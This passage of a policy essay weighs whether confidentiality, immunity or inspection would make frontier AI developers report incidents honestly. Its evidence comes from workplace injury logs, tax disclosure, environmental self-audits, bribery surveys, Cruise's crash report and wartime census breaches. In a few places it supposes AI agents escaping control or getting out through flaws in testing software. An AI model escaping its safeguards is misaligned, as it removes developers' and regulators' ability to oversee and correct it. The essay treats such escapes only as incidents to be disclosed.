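Most people who answer surveys pay little attention to the terms. Presser (1994), in *Informed Consent and Confidentiality in Survey Research*, cites a national study in which about half the respondents could not remember, a day or two later, who had sponsored the survey or what it was for. A developer's lawyers would read the guarantee line by line. They would also know, as Presser notes, that courts have enforced subpoenas for unpublished survey data held by researchers who had no direct part in the lawsuit. The finding that wording makes no difference to households is therefore weak evidence of how a legal department would respond.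 Reassuring language alone probably would not change what a developer discloses, though a real restriction on how the information is used might.

The alarm that Hippler and colleagues found is also unlikely to affect a company, because its lawyers already know that an incident report is sensitive. The gain from promises could be larger for developers than the small one seen in ordinary surveys, because a developer may have a great deal of legal exposure for a promise to remove, while a household filling in a census form has little.

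Doubt about the promise probably does carry over. Mayer concludes that assurances do not work on people who don't believe them, and describes a 1984 survey in which Singer asked about this. Nearly three-quarters of respondents thought a promise of confidentiality would make others more willing to give an interview. Among those who disagreed, 44% said this was because nobody could guarantee the promise. Better-educated people were more likely to say that a promise would matter, and also more likely to say that nothing guaranteed it. If that pattern extends to corporate lawyers, they would value a strong guarantee but be hard to convince that they had one.

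The evidence on individuals applies most directly to whoever writes the first account of an incident. An engineer who finds that her own mistake let an agent escape is in much the same position as the student who cheated, and she can leave the mistake out before any lawyer sees the draft.

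## Evidence from companies whose reports are secret or published

Many American employers have to report the same injuries to two federal agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects the figures for its yearly injury survey, under a CIPSEA pledge of confidentiality. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which can inspect and fine employers, posts the figures it collects online under the employer's name and address. Employers take both sets of figures from one log, where they must record work injuries that need more than first aid.

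Few situations are closer to the choice facing an AI developer than that of a workplace that reports its injuries both confidentially and publicly. If publicity makes employers understate injuries, the confidential report should show more of them. Both reports cover the same year and staff and use the same definitions, so little else could explain a gap.

### Two reports from one log

A 2016 rule led OSHA to publish these figures. The Department of Labor expected publicity to make workplaces safer, much as published hygiene ratings improve restaurant kitchens. David Michaels, who then ran OSHA, said that "no employer wants to be seen publicly as operating a dangerous workplace". An employer worried about this can prevent injuries or stop recording them. Since January 2024, a further rule (OSHA, 2023) has also required some employers to submit records of individual injuries.

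About 40% of the workplaces in the bureau's sample also had to report to OSHA, so their two reports could be compared. Matching the reports is difficult because employers write their names and addresses differently on the two forms. Cohen, Resnick and Herring-Nathan (2019), in *Matching Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Frame Data*, linked about 217,000 OSHA records to the list of more than eight million workplaces from which the bureau draws its sample, but they did not compare injury counts.

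Galantucci (2021), in *Data Linkage in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, used identification numbers that employers had supplied to find 5,476 possible matches. To confirm that two reports came from the same workplace, she checked whether their injury counts agreed. That was sensible for her purpose, but her matches therefore can't fairly measure how often employers told the two agencies different things.

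Comparing confidential reports with published ones has since become harder. To save employers paperwork, the bureau now takes the yearly totals from OSHA for any workplace it can match. Those employers no longer give the bureau separate totals in confidence, so its confidential survey now includes figures that they knew OSHA would publish.

Secrecy appears to increase the share of employers that report at all. Galantucci puts the response rate of the confidential survey, which is compulsory, at about 89%. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, estimates that OSHA received the required totals from only 35% of workplaces for 2016 and 46% for 2018.

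But the two agencies pursue employers very differently. OSHA explains that the bureau writes to each workplace in its sample before the year begins, writes again afterwards, and follows up with those that don't reply. OSHA itself relied mostly on general announcements. In 2019 it identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have reported, and sent postcards to about 27,000 of them. It later tripled the number of postcards and raised the number of employers it cited for failing to report from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022. More workplaces then reported, according to GAO, even though their figures would still be made public. So persistence explains at least part of the difference in reporting, and perhaps all of it.

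A gap between the two injury counts could also come from data-entry errors. For example, a workplace that reported 12 injuries to one agency and 21 to the other may have swapped the digits by mistake. The bureau queries odd figures and corrects them, while OSHA publishes most of what it receives with minimal review. *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation*, which compares the published data with the bureau's injury rates, raises concerns about entry errors in the OSHA files.

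### Injuries that never reach the log

Workers' compensation claims provide a separate record of injuries, because injured workers have a financial reason to file them. Washington State matched its claims from 2002 to 2011 with the confidential survey. *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) reports that the survey included only about 70% of the claims that belonged in it. Fractures and bruises were more likely to be included than sprains and strains, which are easier to overlook or dispute.

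The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* cites other estimates of the missing share that range from 20% to 70%, as well as research that found a small undercount. The estimates vary with the state and with how researchers match records that follow different rules. Compensation claims are incomplete too. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made* summarises a comparison of records from six states. In that comparison, the bureau's survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that led to lost working time, the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 appeared in neither.

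Washington's researchers then asked employers about 171 claims that the survey had missed. In 78 cases the log was wrong, in 25 the employer had filled in the survey incorrectly, and 60 resulted from differences between the two systems' rules. The log was therefore the source of about three quarters of the errors. However, employers supplied these explanations themselves, and one that had deliberately hidden an injury would probably have called it an oversight.

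A confidential survey can't make up for an incomplete injury log. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries that belong in the log, but supervisors record only 75. Even if the manager who completes the survey fully trusts the bureau's confidentiality pledge and copies every entry, the bureau will still miss 25 injuries.

Employers must post a summary of the injury log at the worksite every year and show the log itself to OSHA when asked. An employer that fears an inspection therefore has a reason to leave an injury out of the log months before the confidential survey arrives. To give the bureau a fuller account, the employer would have to keep a second record, which would be evidence that the log was false.

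Fear affects which injuries get recorded. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) describes workers who don't report injuries because they fear losing their jobs or a bonus for a low injury rate, and employers who worry about how recorded injuries will affect their insurance costs and bids for new contracts. Over a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed had come under pressure to give a patient less treatment than needed so that the employer would not have to record the injury.

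Confusion about the rules also contributes to underreporting. Rogers (2020), in *The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Respondent Follow-Up Survey*, found that only 43% of private workplaces in the survey had kept the required log, while 44% said they had not. Only 28% knew to include weekends when counting days off work. In *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics accepted that the survey misses cases but could not identify the leading cause after almost a decade of research.

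Inspection didn't reliably uncover the gaps either. OSHA used to audit the logs of about 250 workplaces a year, and a contractor who analysed the results for 2003 to 2005 found the logs more than 90% accurate. GAO criticised the audits because inspectors had interviewed workers in only about half of them and otherwise relied on evidence from the employer. Inspectors also arrived about two years after the events, when many of the workers had left. The audits and the Washington study covered different industries and used different definitions, so the 90% and the 70% aren't directly comparable. Even so, an auditor who compares an employer's report with the employer's own paperwork will mostly find that they agree.

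Michaels and his co-author Wagner now argue for both publicity and enforcement. According to the American Public Health Association, they think open data create a "spotlight effect" and that OSHA should fine employers who under-report. For AI, the equivalent of the injury log is the developer's internal record of what its agents did. If an engineer leaves something out of that record, promising the legal department confidentiality can't restore it.

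### Tax figures that neighbours can read

Tax authorities usually keep tax returns secret, but Norway has long made people's incomes and tax bills public. Until 2001, people generally had to visit a local office to look someone up. That year the figures went online, and anyone could search them from home. This changed little in some districts, because locally printed catalogues had already listed everyone's income.

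*Taxes on the Internet* (Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen, 2015) tests whether people report more income when it is made public. It focuses on business owners, who can understate their income more easily than employees can. In places where the internet had made income much easier to look up, owners' reported income was about 3% higher than would otherwise have been expected.

The tax office saw the same returns before and after, so the new audience was neighbours, customers and rivals. Reported income measures honesty only indirectly, and some owners may simply have earned more, but it is hard to see why they would have done so in those particular districts. Neighbours may also know things a tax inspector does not, such as that an owner has bought a new boat. Outsiders cannot observe an AI model in this way if its developer keeps it in-house.

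Japan's experience was less encouraging. Until the mid-2000s, it published the names of companies that declared more than 40 million yen of taxable income and of people who owed more than 10 million yen in income tax. *The Effect of Public Disclosure on Reported Taxable Income* (Hasegawa, Hoopes and colleagues, 2013) found that a noticeable number of taxpayers had stayed just below the disclosure thresholds. It found no evidence that companies reported less income after publication ended, as would be expected if publicity had been keeping them honest.

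Some of the taxpayers just under the cut-off may have got there lawfully, for instance by moving income into another year. But the cut-off still gave them a figure to stay below, whereas nearly every Norwegian taxpayer was on the list. A law that published AI incidents only above some level of severity would give developers a similar reason to rate incidents below it. This would be easier than understating income, because a tax office can check income against bank records, while the severity of an incident is often the developer's own judgement.

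### Companies that confess to pollution

American states have tried the protections that AI developers want most in their environmental laws. In 1993 Oregon passed a law that made companies' internal environmental audits legally privileged, and by the end of the decade about half the states had similar laws. Some of these laws granted a safe harbour instead of privilege, and many states offered both.

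If companies had been holding back mainly because they feared their own documents would be used against them, they should have audited more and reported more violations in the states whose laws protected audit documents. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers in 1998 and found no clear effect of the laws on auditing or reporting. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited an earlier Price Waterhouse survey, in which large and medium-sized companies that did no audits ranked worries about confidentiality among their least important reasons. However, the EPA opposed the state laws and was choosing evidence for its side, and both surveys relied on companies' own accounts. States with these laws may also have inspected companies more or less strictly than other states.

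The EPA preferred to offer companies a safe harbour without making their audits privileged. Its 1995 Audit Policy set conditions similar to those *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for AI, including systematic auditing and prompt disclosure. A company that met them did not have to pay the punitive part of the fine. The agency could still recover whatever the company had saved by breaking the law, and the policy did not cover repeat offences or violations that had caused serious harm.

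In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied which sites took up the offer. Sites were more likely to disclose a violation if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer attention. All the sites were eligible for the federal discount, so it can't by itself explain which ones disclosed violations. A recent inspection seems to have made the discount worth having, as the model of a developer's choice predicts.

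*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. Companies' own audits may be good at catching late forms, or companies may have chosen not to disclose the more serious violations they found. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has a list of the violations that companies found and did not disclose.

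In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) tracked sites after they disclosed violations and compared them with similar sites that hadn't. The disclosing sites' compliance and environmental performance improved. Regulators had begun to inspect these sites less, and the improvement suggests that they were mostly right to do so. However, companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been trying to improve.

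An earlier study by the same pair, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), looked at sites that had promised to police themselves under the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record were less likely to keep it.

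Companies can exploit a policy of inspecting them less after they disclose violations. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that hazardous-waste sites that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and that the benefit was larger for sites with poor records. Stafford warned that companies might therefore disclose strategically. An AI developer could do the same by reporting minor errors, such as a mislabelled test result, every few months to look conscientious. A regulator can guard against this by basing any reduction in inspections on the seriousness of what the developer admits, or by keeping some inspections random.

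### Questions that managers skip or answer falsely

Business surveys can be missing many figures even when the law requires companies to answer and keeps their answers secret, as it does for the US Census of Manufactures. *Imputation in U.S. Manufacturing Data* (White, Reiter and Petrin, 2018) found that the Census Bureau had estimated at least one of the figures needed to calculate productivity for 79% of plants in the 2002 data and 73% in the 2007 data.

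The share of plants that refused to answer something may be lower than four in five, because the bureau also substitutes an estimate when an answer fails its checks, and it uses other records instead of requiring some small plants to fill in the form. But secrecy combined with a legal duty clearly does not guarantee complete reports.

*Understanding Unit and Item Nonresponse in Business Surveys* (Willimack, Nichols and Sudman, 2002) explains why companies leave particular questions blank. The employee filling in the form may not have the figure, because the company's accounts use different categories from the form. Another department may have it, but asking takes time that the employee would rather spend on reports for investors or the tax office. Some figures are also commercially sensitive. A confidentiality pledge may help with those, but not with figures the company never compiled. For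 example, an AI developer that doesn't sort its customers by industry will leave a question about its customers' industries blank even if the answer would be kept secret.

False answers are harder to detect than missing ones, and the best attempts to detect them come from surveys about bribery. The World Bank asks managers around the world, in confidence, whether businesses have to pay officials to get things done. In *Does Respondent Reticence Affect the Results of Corruption Surveys?*, Clausen, Kraay and Murrell (2011) added a test to the World Bank's survey in Nigeria to identify managers who were not answering candidly.

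The test replaced the die of earlier deniability surveys with a coin, and heads meant "yes" whatever the truth. Seven of the questions were about wrongdoing. Even a manager who had done nothing wrong should have said "yes" whenever the coin came up heads, so the chance of honestly answering "no" all seven times was at most

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%

The researchers judged that 13.1% of managers were very likely to be holding back. These managers also admitted to less in the ordinary part of the survey when a question implied that they had personally done wrong. The test detects wariness, which doesn't prove guilt, since an innocent manager may also refuse to say "yes" to a question about cheating. It also misses anyone who lies only some of the time.

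Kraay and Murrell (2016) built a statistical model of that partial honesty in *Misunderestimating Corruption* and applied it to a similar survey in Peru. They estimated that corruption was about twice as common as managers' direct answers suggested. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how wary people behave, and there is no independent record of bribes to check it against.

Everyone in these surveys was promised confidentiality, so the surveys can't show how much worse the answers would have been without that promise. *Understanding Corruption and Firm Responses in Cross-National Firm-Level Surveys* (Jensen, Li and Rahman, 2010) provides some indirect evidence. Companies in countries with less press freedom were more likely to skip the questions about corruption or answer them falsely. One explanation is that people trust a promise of confidentiality less where they fear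 the state, although these countries differ from others in many ways, including how common bribery is.

### Crash reports from self-driving cars

Companies that put automated cars on American roads have had to report crashes since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued an order to more than 100 manufacturers and operators. They originally had one day after learning of a serious crash to report it, and ten days to send an update. NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days in 2025.

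NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA still sees the full report and can use it to open an investigation or seek a recall. The order therefore offers companies a way to keep the most informative parts of a report from the public, but it doesn't restrict how NHTSA uses them or provide a safe harbour.

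In the data that NHTSA released during 2025, Tesla had chosen to keep the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes confidential, while Google's sister company Waymo had made its own public. Outsiders cannot read Tesla's accounts, so they cannot judge whether Waymo was more honest with the regulator or whether secrecy made Tesla franker. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of honesty either, because a company whose cars transmit data after every knock will have more crashes to report than one that waits for customers to complain.

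Secrecy did not ensure that Tesla reported crashes on time. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry because many of Tesla's crash reports had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a problem in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The clearest false report came from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Cruise's reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

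Cruise could ask NHTSA to keep its written account from the public, but that account did not tell the regulator that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Fear of press coverage may still have played a part. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the company's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the original collision. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators, but Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

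The firm also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on the day after the crash. If each employee had an independent 5% chance of revealing it, as in the earlier illustration of how secrets leak, the chance that at least one would do so was more than 99%. But California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Having many witnesses is a poor substitute for a record that outsiders can demand, such as the car's video of the whole incident.

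Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000, both small sums for General Motors. It lost more when California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California had this power because robotaxi companies need a permit to operate. SB 53 doesn't require a permit, so a frontier developer that filed a similar report would face only that act's small fine, plus whatever other laws, customers and courts imposed.

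### Secrecy, immunity and inspection compared

Few of these cases involved a change to only one protection, so each supports a narrower conclusion than people debating AI would like.

| Evidence | Secrecy or publicity | Immunity from penalty | Inspection and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US injury reports | No fair measure yet of whether employers tell the confidential survey more | Not tested | Audits based on employers' own records found few errors, while outside claims exposed many missing injuries |
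| Norwegian tax figures | Easier public access raised business owners' reported income by about 3% | Not tested | The tax office saw the returns throughout |
| Japanese tax figures | Taxpayers stayed just below the publication line, and companies did not report less when publication ended | Not tested | The tax office saw the returns throughout |
| Environmental self-disclosure | Legal privilege had no clear effect in surveys of companies | Reduced fines attracted disclosures, typically of minor violations | Recently inspected sites disclosed more |
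| Confidential business surveys | Gaps and false answers remained, with no unprotected group for comparison | Not tested | Not tested |
| Self-driving crash reports | The option of secrecy did not prevent late reports or Cruise's omission | Not tested | Cruise lost far more from its suspension than from fines |

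## Whether the guarantee could hold for a handful of AI developers

Most of the businesses in those studies were among thousands that filed the same form, so a published total gave away little about any one of them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so an industry total could reveal one developer's figure even if every official kept the promise of confidentiality. Officials might also break the promise, since governments have opened confidential records before to use them for other purposes.

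### When a total reveals one company

A competitor is usually best placed to extract a company's figure from a published total, because it knows its own figure and can subtract it. Statistical agencies check for this before they publish. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a technical guide to the methods, recommends a test called the p-percent rule. Call the total *X*, the largest company's figure *x*₁ and the next largest *x*₂. The agency withholds the total if

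*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

The left side is the combined figure for all the smaller companies. If the second-largest company, the best-informed competitor, subtracts its own figure from the total, it overestimates the largest company's figure by exactly this amount. The agency therefore publishes only if that estimate would be at least *p* percent too high.

Suppose five developers, A to E, report how much people use their models. The total is 100, and the agency sets *p* at 15.

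| Market | A | B | C | D | E | Left after A and B | 15% of A | B's estimate of A | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 7.5 | 70 | Yes |
| More concentrated | 50 | 45 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 55 | No |

In the less concentrated market, B's estimate of A's figure is 40% too high. In the more concentrated one, it is only 10% too high, so the agency must withhold the total. A could estimate B's figure almost as closely.

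Agencies also keep the value of *p* secret. If B knew that *p* was 15, it could infer from the publication of the first total that the smaller developers' combined figure was at least 15% of A's. B could then lower its upper limit for A's figure from 70 to about 61.

The rule assumes that nobody knows more than one company's figure. As an example of someone who might know more, sdcTools gives a financial adviser who works for several companies in the same industry. In the less concentrated market, someone who knew the figures for B, C and D would put A at 54, which is only 8% too high. A cloud company that rents computers to several developers might know nearly as much. Developers that publish their own usage figures would also expose the others' figures, since anyone could subtract the published figures from the total.

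Breaking the total down by use makes the problem worse. Suppose that in the less concentrated market, coding accounts for 40 of the 100. A has 30 of that, B has 8, C and D have 1 each, and E has none. Only 2 is left after A and B, less than the 4.5 the rule requires, so the agency must withhold the coding total. It also can't publish both the overall total of 100 and the total of 60 for everything else, because anyone could subtract one from the other to get the coding total. An agency might be able to publish how much people use AI overall but very little about what they use it for, which is what labour economists most want to know.

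Adding random noise would let the agency publish more, but the published figures would be less accurate. Suppose the agency adds noise with a typical size of 7.5, or 15% of A's figure, in the more concentrated market. B's estimate of A would then typically be wrong by about 9, or 18%. But the published total would typically be wrong by 7.5%, and the change from one quarter to the next by more than 10 points, so readers couldn't distinguish 10% growth from no growth. In an industry of 1,000 equal companies, noise equal to 15% of one company's figure would change the total by only 0.015%.

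New noise each quarter would also protect A less over time. If the market stayed the same for a year, B could average the four totals and halve the typical error from the noise.

### Why an incident is harder to disguise

Incident counts are likely to be small, and small counts can reveal what individual companies reported. If an agency announced that all five developers had lost control of a model that year, or that none had, readers would know the answer for each company. *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys*, official guidance from Britain's Government Analysis Function, warns that small counts are especially risky when the data cover most of the eligible population, because an outsider can assume that a particular business is included. If a law made every frontier developer report, outsiders would know that all of them were included. California's emergency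 office may face this problem in January, when its first anonymised summary is due.

A written account is even harder to disguise. Each yes-or-no detail can halve the list of companies the account might describe, so three details can be enough to identify one of eight developers. Identifying one of 100,000 pilots would take 17, which is partly why NASA can publish so much of what a pilot says. If an agent escaped through a flaw in a particular piece of testing software, engineers elsewhere would need that detail more than any other, but reporting it might identify the developer to any rival that knew who used the software.

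Adding noise to incident reports can't solve this. An agency could change the month of the incident or round the number of agents involved, but if it changed how the agent got out, other developers would repair the wrong safeguard.

### Census returns in wartime

Even an agency whose publications protect confidentiality can be made to hand over the original reports. In 1939, FBI officials proposed changing the law so that intelligence agencies could see individual census returns. The Census Bureau objected, and President Roosevelt agreed not to send the bill to Congress. In early 1941, according to Anderson and Seltzer, the administration forced the bureau's director, William Lane Austin, to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, revived the proposal within days of his confirmation.

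Congress hesitated until the United States entered the war. In March 1942 it passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Department give other agencies any record it held "now or hereafter" for use in the war. These records included answers that people had already given under a promise of secrecy.

In August 1943, the Secret Service was investigating reported threats to the president and asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington (Los Angeles Times, 2007). The Census Bureau provided the information seven days later (Scientific American, *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*). The researchers who found the documents concluded that the bureau had broken no law, because a 1942 act allowed such disclosures (Fordham University).

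The bureau had also helped the army find Japanese Americans on the West Coast without naming anyone. Its figures showed which blocks they lived on, as Kenneth Prewitt, a later director, explains in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. Totals that comply with every rule about identifying individuals can still harm the group they describe.

Government agencies also used the act to get business data, making at least 31 requests in about three months of 1942. Some later requests sought production figures for individual plants. Anderson and Seltzer found that businesses generally seem to have accepted this as part of the war effort. Nobody appears to have measured whether businesses' later census returns became less complete.

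Few people knew about the release of names, so the public could hardly have reacted to it. In 1975, a senior official responsible for federal statistics told a professional meeting that he did not know of "one instance" in which government statisticians had broken a confidentiality pledge. The documents on the Washington list came to light more than 30 years later, so the lack of any visible effect on census returns is weak evidence of what a publicly known breach would do.

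### Energy companies and the Justice Department

After the Suez crisis of 1956 disrupted oil supplies and petrol prices rose, the Justice Department asked for the Bureau of Mines' petroleum files. Companies had given the bureau much of this information voluntarily, on forms that let them tick "no" to disclosure. The Interior Department, which ran the bureau, refused the request in the spring of 1957 but gave in that September.

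The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, warned that a few firms accounted for so much of the industry's output that the statistics would be worthless if one large firm stopped cooperating. A voluntary survey of five AI developers would be just as vulnerable. Officials in the president's budget office also worried about the damage, and one wrote, "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better."

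The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which later took over much of this work, had a different weakness, which was that the law required it to share the information it collected. In 1979, energy companies sued over a new financial form that they said was really designed for antitrust investigators (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 1979). Two years later, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in dissent that 27 companies had to answer 7,200 requests for information, and that the Energy Department passed their answers to antitrust enforcers when asked (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1981).

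The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to keep company data confidential. When oil prices rose in 1989 and 1990, it refused to give data for a price-fixing investigation to the Justice Department, which at first closed the case without them. In March 1991 the department's lawyers issued an opinion that the EIA's statute required it to give company data to any federal agency that requested them for official use, including law enforcement. The EIA's website listed this as its policy until 2005. In 2018, long after CIPSEA had passed, only 11 of the agency's surveys used the law's confidentiality pledge, according to its *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019).

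Again, no study seems to have measured whether companies reported less afterwards. The nearest evidence is a set of interviews that the EIA held with 57 energy companies in 2015, described in Bournazian's *Survey Respondents' Perceptions on Data Confidentiality and Data Sharing*. Two-thirds of the companies didn't know that the EIA shared company data with other departments, although half the confidentiality text in its survey instructions was about this. When told, 74% said the sharing did not worry them. Most wanted secrecy to protect them from competitors.

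These companies may have felt they had nothing to hide from the government. They were also a minority of the 243 the EIA had contacted, the ones that agreed to talk, and the interviewer worked for the agency they were judging. An AI developer facing a state lawsuit would probably read the instructions more carefully than they did.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

American law makes tax returns confidential except in specified cases, and officials who disclose them improperly can go to prison. For years the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged immigrants to pay tax whatever their legal status, and assured them that it would not share their data. According to Brookings, about 3.8 million returns for tax year 2022 included at least one of the special taxpayer numbers that many undocumented immigrants use.

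In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and the IRS supplied 47,289. The law allows such disclosures for criminal investigations, but the requesting agency must already have an address for the person, and only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the data. ICE had entered "Unknown Address" for some people, and a single ICE employee received all the responses.

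The courts have distinguished the agreement from the way the IRS carried it out. In February 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the agreement was probably lawful, because the statute lets the IRS disclose addresses in response to a proper request. Two days later, a district judge who had already blocked the sharing found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times" (Fortune, *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE 'approximately 42,695 times'*, 2026). The appeals court upheld her order on 8 September.

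A judge in Massachusetts had meanwhile barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. The government appealed, and at a hearing on 7 October the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax return (Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

Of the three cases, only this one has even rough evidence about later reporting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a marked decline in immigrants' willingness to file taxes. KERO's *Tax Season 2026* (2026) reports that a tax preparer in California lost about a third of her clients. In 2025, Latin Times found preparers whose filings had fallen by 7% to more than half.

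The national totals show no drop, but ordinary growth could hide one. The IRS processed about 138 million individual returns in the 2025 season (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025) and nearly 139 million in 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*). If a third of the 3.8 million returns had disappeared, that alone would have lowered the total by less than 1%. A yearly count of returns with the special taxpayer numbers would be much more useful.

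Even a clear fall would have more than one possible cause. ICE was also arresting far more people, and some immigrants may have avoided all contact with the government regardless of what the IRS did with their returns.

### What a statute can block

AI developers' reports would attract some of the same people who wanted census, energy and tax records. Intelligence agencies would want to know which models can write code for cyberattacks, and prosecutors and plaintiffs would want accounts of incidents.

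| Who wants the report | What a statute can do | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Another federal agency, including for national security | Forbid the agency that holds the report to share it | A later Congress lifting the ban, even for old reports |
| A prosecutor or plaintiff | Protect the report and the developer's copy from subpoenas | Demands for the developer's logs and testimony from its staff |
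| A committee of Congress | Tell the agency to refuse | The committee questioning the developer, or Congress changing the law |
| A foreign regulator | Forbid the agency to share the report abroad | The regulator demanding the same facts under its own law |

A ban on releasing reports to the public does not by itself keep them from the rest of the government. The National Research Council's *Private Lives and Public Policies* (1993) points out that the Freedom of Information Act gives an agency no authority to refuse requests from another part of the government. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984* (1985) that although the law forbade a regulator to publish companies' agreements, the regulator could still give them to other executive agencies. Treanor's *Applicability of Trade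 Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* reached much the same conclusion about housing finance data that a regulator wanted to pass to other financial regulators.

A law meant to reassure AI developers would therefore have to name the other agencies and forbid them to use the reports. The FRONTIER Act's confidential reporting channel would not be enough on its own. California can't forbid federal agencies to use the reports, and SB 53 expressly allows state officials to share incident reports with them.

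National security is the hardest pressure to resist because Congress may agree that it outweighs the promise of confidentiality. Congress agreed in 1942, and it weakened the confidentiality of federal education statistics after the attacks of September 2001. No ordinary statute can stop a later Congress from doing the same to AI reports.

Congress could protect AI developers' reports from use in lawsuits, as it did for companies' census forms after the St. Regis case. However, California's suit against OpenAI shows that a prosecutor may not need the report to sue.

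Legislators have also sought data about particular companies. In the 1920s, a congressional committee asked Ethelbert Stewart, the commissioner of labor statistics, for figures on individual carmakers, and its chairman threatened to issue a subpoena for them. According to a later colleague, Stewart replied, "You do, and I'll burn them first". An official today could hardly protect records by threatening to destroy them, and a committee could instead summon the companies themselves, whether carmakers or AI developers.

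American law has the least effect on foreign regulators. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and fine it for a misleading answer, regardless of what the developer has told the US government in confidence. If Congress made it a crime to comply with these demands, the developer would have to break either US or EU law.

A confidentiality statute would not stop hackers from stealing the reports either. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people from its background-check files. A single office that held every developer's account of its most dangerous models would be an attractive target.

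### Why many promises have held

Defenders of the statistical-agency model reply that these cases are exceptions. Statistical agencies collect confidential answers all the time, and the known breaches are few. The defenders attribute this record to criminal penalties for leaks and the agencies' independence from investigators.

The 1950s provide some support for this. In 1953 the Federal Trade Commission complained that the Census Bureau would not share its returns, and the bureau never did. A few years later the Justice Department sought access to the Bureau of Mines' returns and got it. The Census Bureau had a strict confidentiality statute, while the Bureau of Mines relied mainly on its own practice. The statute had also protected manufacturers' returns soon after its wartime exception lapsed in 1947. A military supply board wanted them, and the government agreed to release them only if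 each company consented.

The threat of prison does little to deter officials who believe an exception allows them to disclose information. Tax law threatens officials with prison for unauthorized disclosure, but the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses because its officials relied on an exception in the same law. A statute with very few exceptions would probably protect AI reports better than one with longer prison sentences.

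Independence helps only if the official who refuses can stay in office. Austin resisted the FBI's proposal and lost his job. The Tax Policy Center's *The New ICE-IRS Data Sharing Agreement Has Three Problems* reports that Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, was among several leaders who resigned around the time of the agreement with ICE. The sharing went ahead, and the courts stopped it only after ICE had the addresses.

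AI developers would have political allies that immigrant taxpayers lack. Anderson and Seltzer find that Congress has usually supported confidentiality once a dispute became public, while executive branch officials and the courts have been less sympathetic. Trade associations and businesses helped persuade Congress to support it in 1962. A few rich AI companies could lobby at least as hard, but a public angry about an AI accident might have little patience with a law that kept the companies' reports secret.

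Developers still have good reason to trust a promise of confidentiality less than an ordinary business does. A shop that fills in a census form is unlikely to interest an investigator, but any investigation of frontier AI will concern the same handful of companies. In the earlier illustration, a confidential report was worthwhile only if the developer thought the chance of it becoming public was below about 14%. A developer's lawyers might accept that risk for usage figures that will be out of date in a year, but they would be more reluctant to accept it for an incident report that a plaintiff could still use in 2030.

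## Ways to protect a report and still inform the public

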